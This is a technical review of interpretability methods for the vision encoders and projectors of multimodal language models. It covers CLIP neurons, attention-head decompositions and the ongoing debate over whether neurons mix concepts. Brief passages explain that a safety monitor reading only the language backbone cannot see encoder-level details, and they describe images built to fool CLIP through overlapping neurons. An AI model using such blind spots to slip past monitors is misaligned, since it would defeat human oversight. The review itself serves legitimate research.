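# Interpreting the vision encoders and projectors that feed multimodal language models

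## From image to language model: the encoder, the projector and the tools for reading them

A multimodal language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Most open ones consist of three networks in a row. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. A small projector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model itself, or language backbone, then processes them together with the prompt and generates an answer. The encoder has usually been trained beforehand on images and their captions, very often in the style of OpenAI's CLIP, and the backbone on text. Papers use "vision-language model" both for CLIP, which only compares images with captions, and for complete systems that write answers. This report calls the first kind a CLIP-style encoder and the second a multimodal language model.

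Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes from its internal activations. Researchers developed many of its tools on text-only language models, so the backbone is a natural place to apply them in a multimodal model. The backbone receives an image only after several hundred million parameters have processed it. If the encoder discards or distorts a detail, a safety monitor that reads only the backbone has no access to the original.

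### One image through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 is a common test subject because it is open and simple. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from a CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14) and the language model Vicuna, which has 7 billion parameters in the smaller version (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

The encoder accepts a square image of 336 by 336 pixels, so a rectangular photograph must first be made square. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes cropping the photograph, which discards its edges. According to Hugging Face's *LLaVa*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, matching the original code requires padding the photograph instead.

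The encoder then cuts the square into patches 14 pixels on a side. Since 336 / 14 = 24, there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each with 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a patch token, and the encoder adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The encoder also includes a class token, a vector that corresponds to no patch and is used to summarise the whole image.

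These 577 vectors pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. Each layer does two things. First, 16 attention heads move information between tokens: for every token, a head computes a set of weights over all 577 tokens and adds up their contents in those proportions. Then a small network, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token on its own. Both steps add their result to the token's vector and leave the old value in the sum:

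$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$$

LN rescales a vector to a standard size. Researchers call the running vector *h* the residual stream. Heads and MLPs only add to it, so apart from a final rescaling, the encoder's output is a sum with one term for each head and each MLP, and researchers can study each term separately.

Attention also means that after a few layers, a patch token no longer describes only its own patch. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) swap the tokens of single objects between images and warn that tokens inside an object's outline can hold information from outside it.

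### How captions shape the encoder

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. An image encoder and a text encoder learn side by side. The class token, after the last layer and one linear map, becomes the vector for the whole image, and the text encoder likewise produces one vector per caption. Scale all vectors to length 1, and write $x_i$ for image *i* and $y_j$ for caption *j*. Their dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is then the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. For a batch of *N* pairs, training minimises

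$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

In contrastive training, the left-hand fraction converts the similarities between image *i* and every caption in the batch into a probability for the true caption, and the loss falls as that probability rises. The right-hand fraction does the same for caption *i* and every image in the batch. The learned number *t* controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each training step compared every image with its true caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

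SigLIP, a successor from Google DeepMind, drops the competition. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every pairing of an image and a caption as its own yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\mathrm{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one. The bias *b* accounts for nearly all pairs being false. Training starts with *t* = 10 and *b* = −10, so a pair with similarity 0 begins with a probability of about 0.00005 of being a match, close to the true rate of 1 in 32,768 for a batch of 32,768 pairs. No term needs a sum over the batch, which saves memory. Zhai and colleagues found the sigmoid loss clearly better in batches below about 16,000 pairs, with little difference in large ones. For interpreting the encoder's vectors,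 the similarities between the two losses matter more than the differences, since both pull an image towards its caption and reward whatever distinguishes one caption from another.

The same similarities can be used to label images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. Researchers write a sentence for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a dog.", encode the sentences and the image, and turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, the operation inside the CLIP loss. Suppose the image has similarity 0.27 with the dog sentence and 0.22 with the cat sentence. At a scale of 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues allowed for *t*, the scores are 27 and 22, and "dog" receives 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. A small difference in similarity can therefore produce a probability close to 1, but that probability depends on which other labels are in the list.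 SigLIP was trained to judge each pair separately, but researchers usually apply a softmax over the candidate labels with it too, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images. It did much worse at counting objects in synthetic scenes or judging the distance to the nearest car.

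### Which vectors leave the encoder

CLIP's own output depends on the class token alone, but LLaVA-1.5 drops that token and keeps all 576 patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. Hugging Face's documentation lists this token selection and layer as defaults. The code of vLLM, a program for running such models, counts one token fewer than the encoder produces to account for the dropped class token. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the original LLaVA paper, reports experiments with patch tokens from before and after the last layer.

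Stopping one layer early makes sense because the contrastive loss depends only on the class token at the top of the network, so the last layer's outputs at the patch positions never affect it. The patch outputs one layer down do affect the loss, because the class token attends to them in the last layer. Training therefore shapes the vectors LLaVA uses, but only indirectly, through what they contribute to the class token's summary of the image.

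Using patch tokens rather than the class token also affects performance. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the class token alone, and the model struggled with questions about the relative positions of objects. A finding about CLIP's image vector therefore may not hold for the vectors that reach a language model, even if both come from the same encoder.

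### The projector

LLaVA-1.5's projector is an MLP with two layers. It maps a patch token *x* to

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where σ is GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives the width of the backbone's input space as 4,096. $W_1$ therefore has 4,096 × 1,024 = 4,194,304 entries and $W_2$ has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216. With two bias vectors of 4,096 the total comes to 20,979,712 parameters.

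| Stage | Vectors for one image | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of raw pixels | 576 | 588 | none |
| CLIP encoder, 24 layers | 576 patch tokens and 1 class token | 1,024 | about 302 million |
| Projector | 576 visual tokens | 4,096 | about 21 million |
| Vicuna backbone, 32 layers | 576 visual tokens, plus the text | 4,096 | about 7 billion |

The encoder has 24 layers with roughly 12 × 1,024² weights each, or about 300 million in total. The projector is about a fourteenth of the encoder's size and 0.3% of the backbone's. It processes each patch token separately, so it cannot compare two parts of the picture or carry information from one position to another, and the encoder or the backbone has to do that instead.

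Training has two stages. In the first, the alignment stage, the projector learns from 558,000 captioned images while the encoder and backbone stay frozen. The second stage trains the projector and backbone on 665,000 examples of instructions paired with answers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to this instruction stage and less to the architecture.

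Other projectors differ mainly in how many visual tokens they produce and where those go:

- A linear map is the simplest. The original LLaVA used a single matrix. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the MLP, with data and resolution unchanged, accuracy on the visual question set GQA rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%.
- A resampler, such as the Q-Former, has a fixed set of learned query vectors that collect information from the patch tokens by attention. The backbone receives one visual token per query, however many patches there were. Resamplers have needed far more data: InstructBLIP trained its Q-Former on 129 million pairs.
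- Token merging joins neighbouring patch tokens, typically in blocks of 2 × 2, and passes each block through an MLP. It would turn LLaVA's 576 patch tokens into 144 visual tokens.
- Cross-attention, which *ProjLens* (2026) lists beside projection layers as a way to couple the two networks, keeps the image out of the backbone's input sequence. Extra attention layers inside the backbone fetch visual information from outside it.

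These designs give investigators different objects to examine. Each visual token in LLaVA-1.5 corresponds to one of 576 squares in the picture, while the output of a resampler query has no such location.

### What current open models use

Newer models keep the basic arrangement but use better encoders and feed visual features into the backbone by more routes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP-2 encoder, a two-layer MLP that merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token, and a Qwen3 backbone. The encoder takes images at their native resolution, so the number of visual tokens varies with image size.

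Qwen3-VL's larger change is DeepStack, which feeds visual features into the backbone at more than one depth. Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder, passes each set through its own projector, and adds the results to the hidden states of the backbone's first three layers at the image positions. This does not lengthen the sequence. In the original DeepStack model, the additional features came from a higher-resolution view of the image. IBM's Granite Vision 4.1 makes seven such additions, according to Du and colleagues: three from intermediate encoder layers and four from Q-Formers that cover the image spatially.

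Opinion on DeepStack is divided. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found that it sped up training but brought no meaningful gain on benchmarks, so the final model omits it. The report also compares two encoders of 300 million parameters and favors the language-aligned one over DINOv3, which was trained on images without text and made the combined model slow to train. Training an encoder on captions helps but isn't strictly necessary. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used an MLP to connect the older DINOv2, also trained without text, to three frozen language models. The captions these models generated scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 with CLIP or SigLIP encoders.

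Newer models also tend to train the encoder further. Qwen3-VL's training freezes the encoder only in the first stage, then updates the encoder, projector and backbone together over about two trillion tokens. The Hugging Face settings file for LLaVA-1.6, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, likewise lists a learning rate for the encoder. Researchers therefore have to check whether findings about the public CLIP or SigLIP weights still hold for the encoders trained from them.

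A few designs have no separate encoder. Adept's Fuyu-8B, from 2023, sends raw image patches through one linear map into the language model, whose early layers must then do the encoder's work. In such models, tools for interpreting the language model cover nearly the whole path of the image, and most of the research on encoders and projectors does not apply.

### Tools for reading the parts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the entries of an internal vector *h*. To test whether patch tokens encode colour, researchers collect tokens with known colours, fit the probe's weights without changing the network, and measure the probe's accuracy on new images. According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), the main drawback of probes is that they need labelled examples and a separate classifier for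 each property. Probes also detect only the properties that researchers choose to test.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d a + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ resemble *h* while keeping most entries of *a* at zero, in the hope that each nonzero entry, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing. The features are unlabelled, so someone has to inspect the images that activate each one to work out what it stands for. Lenses provide labels more directly, by describing a vector with the words or sentences whose vectors are closest to it.

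Ablation switches a component off to see what depends on it, and the result can vary with what replaces the component. Du and colleagues removed the visual tokens at the backbone's input, left those entering at later layers intact, and tested models on roughly 1,800 questions about object attributes. Granite Vision, which scores 73.3% when intact, fell to 11.7% when zeros replaced the tokens but only to 69.8% when the average token replaced them. The original DeepStack model showed the opposite pattern, scoring 76.1% with zeros and 29.4% with the average token. Testing only one replacement would have given the wrong impression of either model.

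A monitor is a detector that runs alongside the model and flags problems, such as an image that seems to contain hidden instructions. It may be a probe on activations or a second model that reads the text. Its position limits what it can detect. A monitor on LLaVA-1.5's language model can read only the 576 visual tokens of the image and their later transformations, because the language model doesn't receive the class token, the output of the encoder's last layer or the individual contributions of the encoder's heads.

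### Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract a property, but not that the model's answer depends on it. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, showed LLaVA-1.5 photographs of dogs and asked whether the image showed an animal. They kept only images for which the answer was yes, then trained a probe at each of the backbone's 32 layers to read the breed from the last token of the prompt. The breed can be read from that token, even though the question has the same answer for every breed.

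A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is absent. When Yu and Lee changed the verb "show" to "feature" in the question, the accuracy of their fixed probes fell by about 40% at layer 13, even though the photograph showed the same dog. The new wording probably shifted the vectors away from the directions the probes had learned, rather than removing the information.

How much of the information in an encoder's features is used also depends on the component that reads them. In tests by Radford and colleagues, a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's image features identified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, whereas zero-shot labelling, which compares features from the same encoder with sentences, reached 88.4%. A projector and backbone use the features in yet another way.

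Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires changing that information and checking whether the answer changes. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue and supplied the edited version at only some of the points where visual information enters the backbone. In Qwen3-VL-8B, changing the tokens at the input switched 81 of 124 answers about the object to blue. Changing only the DeepStack features switched none, and setting them to zero lowered accuracy on the attribute questions by 0.3 percentage points. The DeepStack features reflect the object's colour, but the model's answers hardly depend on them.

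The same features did shift the relative scores of "red" and "blue", but too little to change an answer. In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, on synthetic images of striped shapes, DeepStack features with the wrong stripe direction switched 20% of answers when the input tokens came from a sharp image and 81% when they came from a mildly blurred one. Even with the blurred image, the model answered every question correctly when the DeepStack features and input tokens agreed. On photographs, lowering the contrast at the input produced almost no such change in the answers. A test on clean images can therefore miss a dependence on DeepStack features that appears when the image is poor, and accuracy alone may not reveal it.

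## Neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and words

A neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and written words. They called these multimodal neurons, after a 2005 finding that a neuron in a human brain responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

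The main subject of the work was RN50-x4, a mid-sized CLIP model. Its image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the image, whereas LLaVA-1.5's encoder uses attention between patches. A neuron here means one of the roughly 2,560 filters in the last convolutional layer. An attention step pools that layer's output over all positions into the single image vector that CLIP compares with captions. Because only this step separates the neurons from that vector, their influence on CLIP's decisions is fairly easy to trace.

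### How the team examined a neuron

Feature visualization produces an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. A program computes how the activation would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels accordingly and repeats. The method works badly on a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the optimisation either blends them into nonsense or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text or architecture. They collected images of the theme and trained a linear probe on an early layer to tell them from ordinary pictures. Then they searched for the image *x* that maximises

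$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

*g(x)* is the early layer's activations, *f* computes the neuron's activation from them, and *w* is the vector of the probe's weights. The gradient ∇*f* gives the neuron's sensitivity to each early activation, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The second term is large when the neuron's activation comes from the features that mark the theme, so the same neuron can yield an image of a face, lettering or a building, depending on the theme. The team had trouble making feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why.

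Collecting dataset examples is simpler. The team searched a large collection for the images that activated a neuron most, and also turned English words into pictures of text to find the words that activated it most. Both searches find only the neuron's strongest activations, and most of its activations are much weaker.

To cover the whole range, the team divided a neuron's activations into equal intervals, from the most negative to the most positive, and sampled the same number of images from each. A person then sorted these images into categories without seeing the activations. This gives an estimate of the share of images in each category at each level of activation. The team had to check millions of images to fill the extreme intervals. The plots measure precision, not recall, so they can show that a very strong activation nearly always means a certain person, but not how many pictures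 of that person produce an activation close to zero.

The team also classed 76% of a sample of 50 neurons as interpretable and 18% as polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated but recognisable things. It could not yet interpret the remaining 6%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64% to 88%.

### Spider-Man, people, regions, emotions and money

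Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". The team compared it with a person detector from InceptionV1, an older network that classifies photographs. That detector responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

Donald Trump is the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model that the team examined. In a sample of about 650 hand-labelled images, over 90% of those that activated this neuron by more than 30 standard deviations related to Trump. The neuron responds more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence, and its activation is negative for rainbow flags and Martin Luther King Jr. Only four images in the sample supported the negative result, so the team also tested the top ten search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights". These reliably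 produced activations about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Because a neuron of this kind responds most strongly to one person but also to things associated with them, a moderate activation is weak evidence that the person is in the picture. CLIP represents most people it recognises with a combination of related neurons instead of a dedicated one.

Region neurons respond to place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and the faces of a region's most common ethnicity. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. For 64 neurons in RN50-x4, or 2.5%, the five most activating words were all geographic. Region neurons overall were estimated at about 4%, or up to 8% under a looser definition. One of the Africa neurons responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". On more than 400 labelled images, its strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar national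 symbols, but its far more common medium activations seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. Labelling the neuron from its top examples alone would have missed this apparent response to ethnicity.

Dozens of neurons represent emotions. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to surprised faces, even when most of the face is hidden. A neuron that the team labelled "mental illness" responds to words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho", and more weakly to drugs and sad faces. Its activation is most negative for sport and music events.

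In its summary of the work, OpenAI describes a finance neuron, number 1330, that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Because of links like this, writing on an object can change how CLIP classifies it. For example, CLIP can classify an apple as an iPod when the apple has a paper label reading "iPod".

### From a few neurons to a decision

To find out how neurons combine, Goh and colleagues trained a deliberately sparse classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It gives each class *c* a score

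$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron *j*. Training pushed most of the weights $w_{cj}$ to zero and left about three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among the five highest scores for 56.4% of images, where guessing would give 0.5%. That is poor for an ImageNet classifier but remarkable for one that uses about 3,000 of some 2.6 million possible weights.

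There were so few weights that the team could read them all. A birds neuron raises the scores of bald eagle, kite, magpie, albatross and jay. A string-instrument neuron does the same for violin, cello, banjo, and acoustic and electric guitar, and a dog neuron for Siberian husky and Border collie. Because related classes share a broad neuron, each class's remaining one or two neurons have to distinguish it from its relatives, such as an eagle from a magpie. The neurons roughly follow the hierarchy from which ImageNet took its classes, though CLIP was not given that hierarchy in training. Some groupings are less conventional, such as an underwater neuron that supports a range of water-related classes.

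Like any probe, this classifier doesn't show how CLIP reaches its own zero-shot labels. To study those, the team started from the text. If one ignores differences between positions in the image and the scaling of the vectors, the score for a caption is $a^{\top} W y$, where *a* lists the neurons' activations, *y* is the caption's vector and *W* is a fixed matrix. The product $Wy$ then gives one weight per neuron for any sentence. Applied to sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", this produced short sums:

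- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- surprised = celebration + shock

The sums are tidier than the raw output because the team removed by hand some neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words. The team also tested the neuron with the largest weight for each emotion. When it artificially raised that neuron's activation while CLIP processed a blank image, the score of the emotion word rose. This is direct evidence that CLIP uses these neurons when it compares images with text.

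### Why captions favour such neurons

The team's explanation begins with the text encoder. Networks trained on text tend to learn features for topics, which group words that occur together. When CLIP learns to match images with captions, either the text encoder loses those features or the image encoder develops visual counterparts. Captions also depend on cultural knowledge. A caption for a photograph of a politician speaking usually names the politician and rarely describes the suit and the microphone.

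The contrastive loss fits this account. A film still of Spider-Man, a comic panel and a photograph of a poster with his name on it are likely to have captions that share words. Training pulls all three image vectors towards similar caption vectors, so one unit that detects any of the three can serve for all. But the contrast with wrong captions may not be essential, because the team also examined an earlier version of CLIP that learned to generate captions word by word, and its features looked much the same.

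This argument explains why the image vector should have a common direction for the word and the picture. It doesn't explain why single neurons should line up with such directions, since many neurons together could produce the same vector. On this point, Goh and colleagues report that, in their experience, individual neurons were easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer.

CLIP also learned prejudices from the captions. OpenAI lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism (1895), an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America (395), and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas (1257). The link between terrorism and Islam extends beyond single neurons. Goh and colleagues rendered words as images, recorded the activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. The result for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52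 with "Muslims", the highest for any word without "terror" in it. In the emotion sums, "confident" included a neuron for overweight people and "pressured" included one for Asian culture. OpenAI expected such associations to persist whether CLIP is fine-tuned or used zero-shot, in ways that are hard to anticipate.

### Neurons in transformer encoders

The encoders in multimodal language models are mostly transformers, where the neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs and their influence is harder to follow. A neuron with activation $p_i$ on token *i* adds $p_i w$ to that token's vector, where *w* is the neuron's fixed output direction. A neuron's direct contribution to the class token, the source of CLIP's image vector, is almost constant across images. The neuron influences the image vector mainly through what it adds to all the tokens, which later attention heads carry to the class token.

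Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, isolate this route. For a neuron in layer *l* and an image *I*, they define its second-order effect as

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{m>l}\ \sum_{k}\ \sum_{i}\ \big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{m,k}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W^{m,k}\,w\big)$$

The sums run over every later layer *m*, every head *k* in it and every token *i*. The first bracket multiplies the neuron's activation on token *i* by the head's attention from the class token to token *i*. The second bracket maps the neuron's output direction through the head's matrix *W* and the final projection *P* into the space that images and captions share. Only the first bracket depends on the image. The formula includes the neuron's output that the heads move to the class token, but not the neuron's effects on where the heads attend or on later neurons.

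Another approach is to ablate the neuron and measure the total change in the output, but other neurons often encode the same concept, and later parts of the network compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues compared the two approaches on layer 9 of ViT-B-32, a CLIP encoder with 12 layers. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced the activations of all the layer's neurons with their averages and let the rest of the network react. It was 29.6% when they replaced only the second-order effects with their averages. Ordinary ablation therefore makes the layer look less important than it is.

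Second-order effects matter most in layers 8 to 10, and each neuron's effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images. Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing the effects with their average on all the other images barely reduced accuracy, while doing so only on the 100 images with the strongest effects clearly reduced it. They could also replace each neuron's effect with a single direction in the shared space, multiplied by a number that varies with the image, with almost no loss of accuracy. That direction accounts for 48.2% of the variation in the effects in layer 9. The rest evidently matters little for choosing among ImageNet classes, but it may carry details that ImageNet doesn't test.

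The neurons can also be used to locate objects. To find the pixels that belong to a dog, for example, Gandelsman and colleagues took the 200 neurons whose directions best matched the class name and averaged their activations on each patch. This method correctly labelled 78.1% of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method that uses attention heads.

All the accuracy figures are for the class token, which LLaVA-1.5 discards. In a multimodal language model, a neuron's output can reach the projector without passing through attention, because the neuron writes directly to the patch tokens. A neuron's direct effect could therefore be substantial for the visual tokens even if it is negligible for CLIP's image vector, and the second-order formula would not include it.

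### How often neurons mix concepts

Gandelsman and colleagues could describe a neuron's direction in words because it lies in the space that images share with captions. An algorithm approximates the direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors, selected from those for the 30,000 most common English words or for about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For neuron 4 in layer 9, it selects the words "snowy" and "frost" and descriptions of snowflakes and extreme weather. For neuron 2914, it selects the words "yacht" and "cabriolet" and descriptions of a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a Bullmastiff's neck folds.

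Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each neuron corresponds to multiple concepts, often unrelated ones. In the main text, they support this with examples but don't give the percentage of neurons that mix concepts. They needed 128 texts per neuron to come close to the original accuracy, but this doesn't mean each neuron has 128 concepts, since a sum of enough text vectors can approximate almost any direction.

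In a stronger test, the team used the overlaps to try to fool CLIP. They picked two classes, found the 100 neurons that contributed most to telling them apart, and collected words that those neurons associate with the wrong class. For example, "elephant" counts towards "dog". A language model wrote scenes that combined such words with the right class, and an image generator drew them. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs as deer, compared with 0.3 per 100 when the neurons were chosen at random and 3.3 when the words were picked for their similarity to the difference between the two class names. Four other pairs of classes gave rates between 5.3 and 8.0 per 100. The overlaps can therefore change CLIP's classifications, though most of the pictures did not fool it.

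In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had made the labelled plots of activation levels for Goh and colleagues, challenged the idea that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes at length, Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to poor tools and poor descriptions. The essay's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Goh and colleagues had cited it as a true case of two unrelated concepts, because feature visualization produced both a whiskered head and chrome bodywork. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet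 train, and round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October says that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

When the things a neuron responds to have no visible feature in common, Cammarata suggests that the neuron has grown offshoots. One language-model neuron responds to "iy", to "diy", which contains it, and to "do it yourself", which has the same meaning as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Goh and colleagues had noticed similar neurons in CLIP, including one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They suspected that such concepts began with a superficial overlap, in this case in spelling, and then spread in different directions.

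Cammarata's percentages come from language models. They treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activations as separate "poles", so a neuron with one meaning on each side counts as two clean poles. In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives a figure of about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons, compared with the 1.7% that Cammarata had interpreted in 2023. Mowshowitz warns against comparing that 1.7% with the 90%. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look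 mixed.

Research on language models also supports working with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Steinhardt is an author of both this paper and the one on second-order effects. A computation can depend on only a few neurons even if those neurons don't each have a single meaning.

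These figures don't settle the question for CLIP. Part of the disagreement may come from how the neurons are described. A method that draws on common words and descriptions of ImageNet objects will tend to describe a V-shape detector as a list of pointed things, which looks like a mixture of concepts. In Gandelsman and colleagues' examples, the list for neuron 391 includes a wooden sled, a cutting board, "cedar" and "woodworking", all of which "wood" would cover. No single word obviously covers the limousine and the Bullmastiff. The labelling method of Goh and colleagues could decide individual cases. If "V shape" predicts a neuron's activation on new images, across its whole range, better than "cat or car" does, it is the better description. The fooling pictures work under either description, because an elephant in the scene raises the score for "dog" whether or not a person can name what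 the two have in common.

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a list of neurons would omit some of the information in CLIP. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes the neighbourhood. Its researchers found no single neuron for San Francisco, and no combination of neurons, such as "California" and "city", that represented it. They suspected that the information is encoded as a direction across many neurons or as some more complicated shape. This is one reason researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP.

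## Splitting CLIP's representation into attention heads, sparse features and patch tokens

CLIP's image vector is a sum, and researchers can group its terms by layer, attention head or patch instead of by neuron. They can also use a sparse autoencoder to learn new features instead of studying the network's own units. Most of this work concerns the class token, which becomes CLIP's image vector, but a multimodal language model usually receives the patch tokens.

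### Contributions of layers, heads and patches

The class token ends up as the sum of what the heads and MLPs have added to it, and a matrix *P* then maps it into the space that images share with captions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the fact that *P* is linear and therefore acts on each term separately:

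$$M(I) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l} P A^l + \sum_{l} P F^l$$

*M(I)* is the vector for image *I*, $z_0^0$ is the class token's starting value, and $A^l$ and $F^l$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer *l* add to the class token. The encoder also rescales the class token just before applying *P*, using a mean and a standard deviation. Both are fixed for a given image, so the rescaling can be folded into the terms.

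The attention part splits further, because each head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens. One head's use of one token contributes

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention from the class token to token *i*, $W^{l,h}$ is the matrix of head *h* in layer *l*, and $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token as the layer receives it. Adding these vectors over all tokens gives the contribution of a head. Adding them over all layers and heads gives the contribution of a patch. Either result lies in the same space as the captions, so its dot product with a caption's vector is the amount by which that head or patch raises or lowers the caption's score, before CLIP scales the image vector to length 1.

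To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over the ImageNet validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy. They used OpenCLIP models, which have CLIP's design but were trained on a public dataset. In a ViT-L encoder with 24 layers, replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Accuracy also changed little when they replaced the attention terms of every layer except the last four, but it fell drastically when they replaced those too. This leaves 64 heads to explain, 16 in each of the last four layers.

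Despite this result, the MLPs and early layers may still affect the representation indirectly. The sum counts only direct contributions, so it attributes neurons' second-order effects, which the same three researchers later measured, to the late heads.

### Describing a head with text

A head's contribution varies from image to image, and the directions in which it varies most indicate what the head tracks. Principal component analysis would find those directions, but they would come without names. Gandelsman and colleagues restrict the search to directions that correspond to sentences. For a set $\mathcal{T}$ of sentences and contributions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ from *K* images with average $\bar c$, they want the explained variance

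$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k-\bar c)\big\rVert^2$$

to be as large as possible, where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that some combination of the sentences' vectors can produce. No formula gives the best set directly, so their algorithm, TextSpan, selects one sentence at a time:

1. Record the head's contribution for each of the *K* images, and encode a large pool of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder.
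2. Take the dot product of each sentence's vector with each contribution, and pick the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Remove the chosen direction *r* from every contribution and every remaining sentence, by replacing each vector *v* with $v - \frac{v\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$.
4. Repeat until the set has the desired size.

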